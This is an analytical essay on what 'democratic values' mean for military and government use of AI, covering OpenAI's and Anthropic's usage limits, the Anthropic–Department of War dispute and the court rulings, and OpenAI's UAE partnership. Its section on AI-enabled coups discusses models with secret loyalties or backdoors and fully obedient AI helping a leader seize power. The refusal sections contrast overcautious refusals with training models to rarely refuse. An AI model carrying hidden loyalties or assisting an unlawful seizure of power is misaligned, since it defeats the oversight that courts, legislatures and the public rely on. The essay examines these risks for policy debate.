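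The newer text is better in some ways, because a ban on harming people is hard to reconcile with supplying an army, and the principles make it clearer what OpenAI will support. In a June 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had long prohibited automating high-stakes national-security decisions without appropriate human review.

On weapons, though, OpenAI moved from a ban to a set of conditions in less than two years. In February 2026 it had also announced an absolute rule against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI calls that rule consistent with the July principles. That can be true only if its contract is stricter than its general policy, or if the February rule was less absolute than it sounded.

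#### Allies that are not democracies

OpenAI accepts that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", but it may still work with them. Their strategic value can count in their favour but "should not decide the question by itself". OpenAI will also consider how they are governed, how well they protect rights, whether oversight is meaningful, and how risky the particular project is. It may narrow or end a partnership if a partner keeps acting against the principles.

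This policy follows the use reading more than the holder reading, because a non-democratic partner can qualify and a democratic one can still have a request refused. However, it is hard to apply to surveillance. OpenAI opposes mass domestic surveillance because it undermines the relationship between a government and its people "on which democratic accountability depends". A monarchy without national elections has little such accountability to undermine, so this reason gives the least protection to the people most exposed to surveillance. They have to rely on OpenAI's separate commitment to human rights.

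### The rules the US government set for itself

In October 2024 the US government had adopted limits of its own. Alongside NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, it issued the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). This barred agencies from using AI in national-security systems with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise rights protected by US law, such as free speech and assembly
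- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity, sex or religion
- infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
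- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning their readers
- take people out of the actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The rule on tracking would have covered a national-security agency's request for the list of protest organisers, but only if protest was the sole reason for tracking them. The agency could have avoided the rule by citing a second reason. Other rules prohibited only what was already unlawful. DFRLab's expert review, *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, praised the memorandum's approach to managing risk but found some prohibitions narrowly drafted and the means of accountability inadequate. The framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

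These prohibitions no longer apply, because Trump rescinded the framework along with NSM-25. The public text of NSPM-11 replaces them with a short passage on accountability, which bars national-security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The Constitution and privacy law still apply, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. EPIC objects that agencies get little information on how to meet these obligations. Trump also ordered a more detailed policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so agencies may have further rules that the public cannot read.

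The table applies the 2024 framework and the two companies' limits to four hypothetical cases. The entries are interpretations, since none of the texts discusses these cases.

| Case | 2024 framework (rescinded) | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US security agency uses purchased phone records to list the organisers of a protest at home | Prohibited if protest is the only reason | Probably excluded, though "mass" is undefined | Excluded if the aim is retaliation, or if the analysis is unauthorised or unconstrained |
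| The agency does the same to protesters in a foreign city | Probably not prohibited, because the rule protects rights under US law | Allowed if it is lawful foreign intelligence | Not excluded as domestic surveillance |
| Drones choose which tanks to destroy within an area and time set by a commander | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Excluded for now if this counts as fully autonomous | Possibly allowed after heightened scrutiny |
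| A model decides, with no human review, that a person may be detained | Not on the prohibited list, but probably subject to human oversight as a "high-impact" use | Not among the two exclusions | Excluded |

### The Council of Europe's convention

A treaty could bind governments more firmly than a president's memorandum or a company's policy. The nearest candidate is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, is separate from the European Union. Its convention requires governments to make sure their own use of AI is consistent with human rights, and to adopt measures against using AI to undermine democratic institutions.

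Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), a country need not apply its rules to AI activities that protect national-security interests, and national defence is outside its scope altogether. The first exemption is given on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human-rights law, and the country's own democratic institutions, which are duties countries already have. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security exemption a "blanket exemption" that applies whatever type of entity is involved, so it could cover a private contractor as well as a spy agency.

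The treaty is not yet in force either. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Eunews reported when countries began signing it in September 2024. By October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States had signed but not ratified it.

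### People outside the country

Both companies limit surveillance at home but accept foreign intelligence work. Amodei supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence", and OpenAI does not rule out intelligence operations. Kristina Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objects that this makes everyone else a legitimate target. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (Irion, 2026), she points out that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333 authorise the United States to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Amodei's condition that foreign intelligence be lawful therefore still allows a great deal of surveillance.

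One reply is that a government can stop voters, journalists and opposition politicians at home from holding it to account if it watches all of them. Watching people abroad does not weaken that government's accountability in the same way, and every democracy needs some foreign intelligence. This is a good reason for stricter rules at home, but it depends on seeing democracy as a procedure for controlling one's own government. If democratic values also include privacy as a human right, as they do in the OECD's list, then whether mass surveillance violates those values should not depend on a person's nationality.

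It can also be unclear who counts as part of a country's domestic population. Irion cites the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud service to store and analyse millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. An elected government was using an American company's technology. Whether this use was domestic under OpenAI's definition depends on whether people in those territories are within Israel's jurisdiction, which is disputed.

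OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is narrower in scope than the company's principles, and only the contract binds the Pentagon. The clause OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" broadly means citizens and permanent residents. OpenAI's principles protect a foreign student in Chicago, but this clause apparently does not.

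Irion wants binding international rules on surveillance, and a national-security exception in international law limited to real national defence. The Council of Europe's convention shows that governments are far from agreeing to this.

### Companies as judges of their own compliance

OpenAI decides whether each project fits its principles. It compares the process to common law, with each decision adding to a body of "case law". Courts in common-law countries publish their judgments, so anyone can criticise them or rely on them later. But OpenAI promises only to share its precedents "with the company" and to communicate any resulting changes to its principles. People outside the company may therefore hear about a change but not the case that led to it.

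Outsiders also could not check the contract when The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) examined it in March, because OpenAI had published only excerpts. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told the outlet that only releasing the contract could settle what it permits. A former Pentagon official called the condition that surveillance be "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". The Intercept was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, but the concern has a precedent. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the National Security Agency did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Edward Snowden's leaks showed months later that it did so routinely. Agencies call this kind of collection "incidental" when the official targets are foreigners.

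OpenAI replies that it does not have to rely on the Pentagon's word, because its models run only in the cloud, on a system whose safeguards it controls, and its own security-cleared staff are involved. In February it wrote that this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms.

These protections are stronger than a written policy alone because software that screens requests can block some abuses as they happen. But they depend on what OpenAI can see, and in the July principles it accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. Even with full access, OpenAI may be unable to tell whether a request to match phone records to home addresses targets spies or protesters. Trump has also directed agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially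 change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which could make it harder for a company to enforce its limits.

Irion expects contract terms to fail and thinks only limits built into the model would be a reliable deterrent, which would require AI whose own behaviour is democratic. OpenAI includes rules for model behaviour among its safeguards, alongside contracts and monitoring. But a model that sees only the records, and not the reason for the request, has the same difficulty as a human monitor.

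### Help for public overseers

OpenAI also replies that it should not be the main judge of governments. It supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, and it wants public bodies to check how governments use AI. Its August 2026 announcement, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (OpenAI, 2026), sets out a plan to give oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products over a year. OpenAI will also test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind a decision made with AI, including the system's inputs and outputs and the other software it used. The reviewers will keep control of the evidence and findings, and OpenAI says it has no role in overseeing the government.

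The programme addresses a weakness in oversight by officials with security clearance. They can see classified work that journalists cannot, but a small team cannot read the output of thousands of AI agents by hand. Better records would also help with the list of protest organisers, because a reviewer could see that an official had asked for the names of people not suspected of any crime, and could find names that matched no phone record.

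Still, $5 million is a small sum for this task, and part of it comes as credits for the supplier's products. OpenAI says it will make the tools work with other companies' models "where feasible", which would reduce overseers' dependence on it. Only authorised government officials will have access to the findings, so voters will learn of an abuse only if one of those officials is able and willing to tell them. The tools also give overseers no new powers, so a reviewer can do little if an agency withholds its records or if the law permits what the agency did.

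## The view that elected governments should decide how AI is used

OpenAI's oversight programme leaves the company to decide which government projects its models may serve. Officials at the US Department of War consider this undemocratic. They think an elected government should decide, within the law, how its military uses AI, and that a supplier adding its own limits takes the decision away from voters. This view is close to the use reading, but legality is the only test, and public institutions rather than companies apply it.

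### The case for elected control

The argument is that voters who dislike how the military uses AI can remove the politicians responsible, but cannot remove the head of an AI company. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which writes the laws on war and surveillance and controls the money. Courts can hear people who say the government has wronged them. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made a blunt version of this argument in a social-media post of 27 February 2026. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Judge Rita Lin quoted the post in full in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*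 (2026).

Someone who agrees with both of Anthropic's exclusions can still accept this argument, because a supplier that can forbid surveillance could later forbid other uses. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right, but one businessman made the decision, and Ukrainians could not overrule him.

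The political scientist Peter Feaver defended the underlying principle in *Armed Servants* (2003), a study of how civilians control soldiers. He argued that elected leaders have a "right to be wrong". Generals may know better than the president whether a plan will work, but they should give their advice and then obey, since otherwise the people with the weapons would be in charge. A software company is outside the chain of command, but one whose models do much of the military's planning would have some of the same power as soldiers.

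Two federal appeals judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, offered a more practical defence at a hearing in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that they doubted a court could second-guess Hegseth about such an unpredictable tool. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said. Trump appointed both judges, but neither works for the department.

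Anthropic accepts much of this view. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. The disagreement is about whether a company may decline in advance to sell its product for certain lawful purposes. Other companies do this, including the drug maker Pfizer, which stopped supplying its products for executions in 2016. Executions are a lawful activity of elected state governments, and those states had to look for other drugs or methods.

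Whether such a refusal amounts to a veto depends on whether other companies sell similar models. A company's limits apply only to its own product, but if no other company has a model good enough for the task, those limits come much closer to being the country's policy.

### Command reliability

The department wants models to have command reliability, the dependable execution of authorised orders. This requires more than obedience. A reliable system has to act on what a commander means, since following the literal words can be disastrous. It has to finish a lawful task once started, but stop when told to. It also has to ignore commands from an intruder with a stolen password, and nobody outside the chain of command must be able to change its behaviour unnoticed. Trump's order that no supplier may disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge serves this last requirement.

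A model fails the test if it refuses a lawful order or invents names to fill a list of suspects. Command reliability therefore requires much of what engineers mean by alignment, with the model aligned to the commander's intentions. But the department is willing to accept less alignment in exchange for speed. Hegseth wrote in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release. Accepting imperfect alignment is hard to reconcile with demanding dependable obedience, because an imperfectly aligned model sometimes departs from its operator's orders.

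The definition of command reliability doesn't mention elections. The first principle of China's armed forces is obedience to the Communist Party, so a command-reliable model would suit the Party well. An autocrat may have more reason to want one than a president, because autocrats often worry about whether their soldiers will obey. If China and the United States ran identical models, the only difference between democratic and authoritarian AI would be the institutions giving the orders.

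Supporters of this view can accept that, since they think democracy belongs in institutions. But their view implies that democratic values place no requirements on a model's behaviour that the Chinese government would not also impose.

### What "any lawful use" asks for

In his January strategy, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

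The term governs what the customer may do, but does not by itself require the model to comply. A supplier can limit use through the contract, through software that screens requests, and through the training that shapes how the model responds. Removing the contractual limits leaves the other two, so a military user with every legal right to an answer may still get a refusal. Hegseth's strategy also rules out models with ideological "tuning". That restriction applies to training, but his stated concern was whether answers are truthful, not whether models refuse.

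The word "lawful" also leaves open who checks whether an order is legal. A model could assume that an authorised user's order is lawful, carry it out, and leave the checking to lawyers and courts. The word would then constrain officials but not the model, which would act as it would under a contract allowing any use. Or the model could assess legality itself and decline illegal orders, as proposals for law-following AI suggest. But the model would then be exercising the judgment that Hegseth did not want a supplier to exercise.

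Both kinds of model would compile the list of protest organisers from legally purchased phone records. They would respond differently only if the official asked, without a warrant, for something like the organisers' private messages.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the department

#### From the 2025 contracts to the refusal

In July 2025 the department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or "military utility", or "enhance military decision making", for purposes from logistics to "warfighting".

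Anthropic was already a willing military supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The terms for the department's users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those prohibitions were in force.

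The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give commercial models to all three million of the department's staff. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. For three months Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

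On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it until 5pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

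#### The label and OpenAI's agreement

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later described a much narrower ban, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers and could write software for the department with it under a general licence.

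On 28 February OpenAI published the terms of its new agreement with the department. It lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", a phrase that The Decoder called the sticking point because it is so broad. But OpenAI kept control of the safeguards around its cloud-only models. It asked the department to offer other companies the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not get the label.

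OpenAI's agreement complicates the department's argument because it gave OpenAI more technical power over military use than Anthropic had. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in service. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two contractual exclusions. If a veto means being able to stop an operation, OpenAI's screening software comes closer to one than those exclusions did.

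An amendment of 2 March prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Amodei had given the use of purchased data as an example of surveillance that is legal but, in his view, should not be. So within days of blacklisting Anthropic, the department accepted a written limit on much the same practice. The department could reply that it gave nothing up, since OpenAI reports that it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. In that case, it is hard to see what the department would have lost by accepting Anthropic's surveillance exclusion.

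Michael set out the formal reasons for the label in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war, that its terms would restrict the department more than the law does, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. In a later court declaration, he explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.

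That is the best evidence for the charge of a veto, because no commander wants to phone a supplier during an operation. It was also an offer to be flexible about rules that would otherwise have had no exceptions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

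#### The court rulings

The department applied the label under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Legal basis | Court | Ruling | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, a 2010 law on the department's national-security systems | Federal district court, Northern California | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Ruling still in effect in late September |
| Section 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) | Label stands; Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in late November |

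In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also ruled that the label did not fit the statute, which defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system. But she wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal.

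The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the label while the case went on. Its order named Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows. The judges did not want to manage how the department gets its AI "during an active military conflict". In September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

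Under this reasoning, the government can legally exclude a supplier because it can't rely on that supplier to follow commands. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not a supply-chain risk under the law, ABC News reports. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks Congress had narrower threats in mind, and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary. Unlike a saboteur, who hides what a product will do, Anthropic announced its limits before the department bought, so the department could plan around them or buy from someone else.

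On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

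As December 2026 began, only one of the two labels was still in effect. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work off Claude and had begun using versions of leading models tuned for the military. Replacing the supplier took about seven months. That delay is a serious drawback in wartime, but the department's ability to switch suggests that Anthropic's limits did not amount to a veto.

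### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A model can still refuse requests under a contract term about lawful use, unless another term restricts refusals. In September 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had sought a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in a heavily redacted update to OpenAI's 2025 contract, version "P00003", which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. A separate document that both parties signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day.

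OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase was in the final agreement. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that the department had proposed the language and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The government's account changed within a day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released records and the executed contract.

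The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received is marked as a draft. That supports the first account. However, agencies do sometimes release the wrong files, and both parties to the contract now agree that the clause was not in it. The public evidence does not settle which version is final. It seems clear, even from OpenAI's account, that the department asked for the clause.

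What the department meant by it is less clear. Some refusals are errors. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An agency that studies dangerous diseases needs a model that will discuss them, and an army needs one that will discuss explosives. It is reasonable to ask for fewer refusals of that kind in a contract. But a refusal rate includes both mistaken and justified refusals. If a supplier trains a model to lower the rate without distinguishing between the two, the model may also become more willing to help with an unlawful order.

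### Who decides what the law allows

An "any lawful use" standard protects people only as far as the law does, and Amodei objects that the law on purchased data has not caught up with AI. Supporters of elected control can answer that Congress is free to change the law, and that if it hasn't, a company should not do so in its place. This answer is strong when Congress has considered a practice and chosen to allow it, but weaker when the practice has only recently become possible, because Congress may not have voted on it.

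Even where a law exists, the executive interprets it first, often in secret. From 2006 a secret court approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, accepting the government's reading of the statute. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Congress ended the programme in its existing form the same year. An AI model that relied on the government's view of what was lawful would have helped to run the programme for nine years.

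Defenders of elected control can fairly point out that democratic institutions corrected the mistake, although doing so took nine years and required a leak.

OpenAI's contract shows how limits on AI use can depend on the executive's own rules. The published clause bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes that policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The excerpt dates the weapons directive to January 2023 but attaches no such date to the surveillance rules it names.

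Congress is elected too, and courts enforce the laws it passes, but people who argue for elected control often treat the president as the whole of elected government. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that commanding the armed forces did not make the president commander of the country's industries. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act had a stronger legal basis than Truman's seizure, because Congress passed that act. The supply-chain laws are also acts of Congress, so the two courts spent much of their effort on what Congress meant by "risk", and a court that strikes down the label is enforcing Congress's decision over the president's.

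### Orders that soldiers must refuse

Obedience has always had limits in the chain of command that Hegseth describes. American military law presumes that orders are lawful and punishes soldiers who disobey them, but the presumption does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys such an order can face trial for it, so a model trained never to refuse would be more obedient than the law allows a soldier to be.

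There are good reasons to be more cautious about refusals by a machine than by a soldier. A model may see only a spreadsheet, while a soldier sees the village and knows who is in it. A soldier who refuses wrongly can also face a court-martial, which a model cannot. And one soldier's bad judgment affects one post, but thousands of copies of a model share the same training and could all make the same mistaken refusal at once, in the middle of a battle. These reasons support keeping refusals rare and predictable but not eliminating them, because a mistaken willingness to obey would also occur in every copy.

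#### Obedient AI and coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain why the loss of human refusal could matter so much. People who seize power have always needed help. They need soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep the state running and engineers to keep the power on, and if enough of those people refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do these jobs would remove the need for their help. The paper identifies three dangers:

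- AI systems could be loyal to a single leader, such as a head of state, rather than to an institution or the law.
- Developers could build in secret loyalties that nobody else detects.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

The first of these is close to command reliability with no exception for unlawful orders. The leader might already hold office, as in a self-coup, where an elected president uses the powers of the office to escape its limits. This could happen without misalignment, since the AI systems would be doing what their operator wanted.

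South Korea came close to a self-coup in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special-forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and that he had not carried out the order. Lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in 2025, it credited citizens' resistance and the half-hearted performance of soldiers and police. Yoon was an elected president at the top of the chain of command, so a fully obedient AI system given the same order would have cleared the chamber.

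One reply is that human soldiers are not much of a safeguard. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010, and about half succeeded, generally with soldiers' help. AI systems that obey only the lawful chain of command could stop a general from overthrowing an elected president. That is a real advantage, but the same obedience makes it easier for the president to stage a coup. In an established democracy with a loyal army, a coup by the president may be the greater worry.

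Another reply is correct that today's models cannot replace an army, and the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* is about far more capable systems. But contracts and training practices set expectations before such systems arrive, and a president who already has obedient AI is unlikely to ask for a less obedient version.

Officials at the Department of War could also use this argument against the companies. A model's developers are best placed to build a secret loyalty into it, and Davidson and his co-authors count the leaders of AI companies among those who might seize power. Michael's worry about "hidden biases or backdoors" is therefore reasonable in general, even though the government produced little evidence for it in Anthropic's case. Moving unchecked control from a president to a chief executive would not help. The paper recommends instead that developers train models not to assist with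 coups, that outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable systems.

Such a refusal would barely reduce command reliability in ordinary operations, because hardly any orders involve closing a parliament or cancelling an election. Recognising such an order would be hard, because leaders who attempt self-coups usually claim that the law is on their side, as Yoon did when he cited his emergency powers. Few people would want a model to settle a constitutional dispute, but it may not have to. The soldiers in Seoul did not rule on whether martial law was valid, but their slowness gave the legislature time to vote. A military system could likewise be designed to hold any order directed against a legislature, a court or an election until a second authority, outside the president's control, has confirmed it.

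## Whose values the phrase names

An engineer asked to build AI on "democratic values" may not know whose values are meant, because the people who use the phrase speak for different groups: Americans, allied governments, citizens of democracies, or all of humanity. OpenAI has spoken for several of these groups, depending on its audience.

### Who "we" are

In March 2025 the White House was collecting proposals for what became its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, sent it a paper describing democratic AI as "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for". His three principles resembled those in OpenAI's definition of May 2025, except that he also wanted to stop governments from using AI "to threaten or coerce other states".

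Lehane wanted the government to sort countries into three tiers of access to American AI:

- **Tier I:** American allies, and other countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and are unlikely to let American chips leak to rivals.
- **Tier II:** countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III.
- **Tier III:** China and a small group of countries aligned with its Communist Party, which could not use democratic AI at all.

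No tier depends on whether a country holds elections, so a monarchy with strict customs enforcement could be in Tier I and a democracy with lax enforcement in Tier II. Lehane does expect Tier I countries to use AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens", which is a real test of how they use it. But he wants countries to commit to principles "set out by the US government", so other democracies would follow a standard their own voters had no part in setting.

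Lehane also counts some laws and bills from democracies among China's advantages, including the European Union's rule that lets copyright holders opt out of AI training and bills in American states, some of them modelled on EU regulation. A democratic law can still be bad policy, so this isn't a contradiction, but in his paper he gives more weight to American companies' freedom to build than to what elected legislatures elsewhere have chosen.

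The Intercept's *OpenAI’s Pitch to Trump* (2025) concluded that Lehane had left democratic values "largely undefined beyond their American-ness". That slightly overstates the case, because none of Lehane's three principles is unique to America. The article also noted that the word "humanity" never appears in Lehane's paper, although OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, replied that working closely with the US government was critical to the mission, since the United States was "uniquely positioned to help shape global norms". On that account, the United States would make the decisions about a technology meant to benefit everyone. A former employee told The Intercept that some foreign colleagues had wondered what would happen to their own countries once the United States had superintelligence.

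Three months later, OpenAI's "we" included Europe. *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), its paper for European readers, argues that the United States and Europe have long spread democratic values together and should do the same with AI. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a different group at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Her "tech NATO" would let the five most technologically sophisticated democracies set the rules, according to Hendrix's (2025) *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*. At the same hearing, Altman said he wanted "the whole world on the US stack", meaning American chips, models and applications.

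These groups differ greatly in size. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord et al., 2026), the yearly assessment by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, estimates that 26% of people live in democracies, including 7% in liberal democracies. But a country's government is a poor guide to its people's values, and many of the 74% who live under autocracies may hold democratic values that their rulers reject.

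### The Abu Dhabi data centre

OpenAI's first partnership under its democratic AI programme was with the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States and said a consortium led by the Emirati company G42 would build it. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster there, under an initiative "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". The Emirates agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return, and to become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

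The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that ban political parties. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) rates the country "Not Free", with 18 points out of 100. It scores 5 out of 40 for political rights and 13 out of 60 for civil liberties, with zeros for independent courts and free media. Freedom House also gives it 28 out of 100 for internet freedom and describes long prison sentences for human rights defenders over what they published online. The activist Ahmed Mansoor has been in prison since 2017 over such posts.

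G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. The Intercept cites a 2019 Reuters investigation into mercenary hackers who worked for Emirati intelligence under him and broke into devices around the world, including those of Americans. When The Intercept asked how the partnership fitted OpenAI's democratic mission, the company pointed to an article in which Lehane had written that "Authoritarian regimes would be excluded." The partnership is consistent with that statement only if "authoritarian" means aligned with China, which is roughly how Lehane's tiers sort countries.

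#### The defence and the critics

OpenAI's best defence is that staying away would not make the Emirates freer. In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, Lehane said the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. On this view, a Gulf state that cannot buy American systems will buy Chinese ones, and its residents may get a chatbot that tells them less. American officials can also attach conditions. In March Lehane had suggested barring data centres abroad from supporting military or intelligence missions for "human rights violators". Applied strictly, that ban could rule out work for the host country's own security services.

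Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the programme as a way for countries to determine their own future in AI. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," he said (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). In a democracy, "they" might mean the public, acting through its representatives, but in Abu Dhabi it would mean the rulers.

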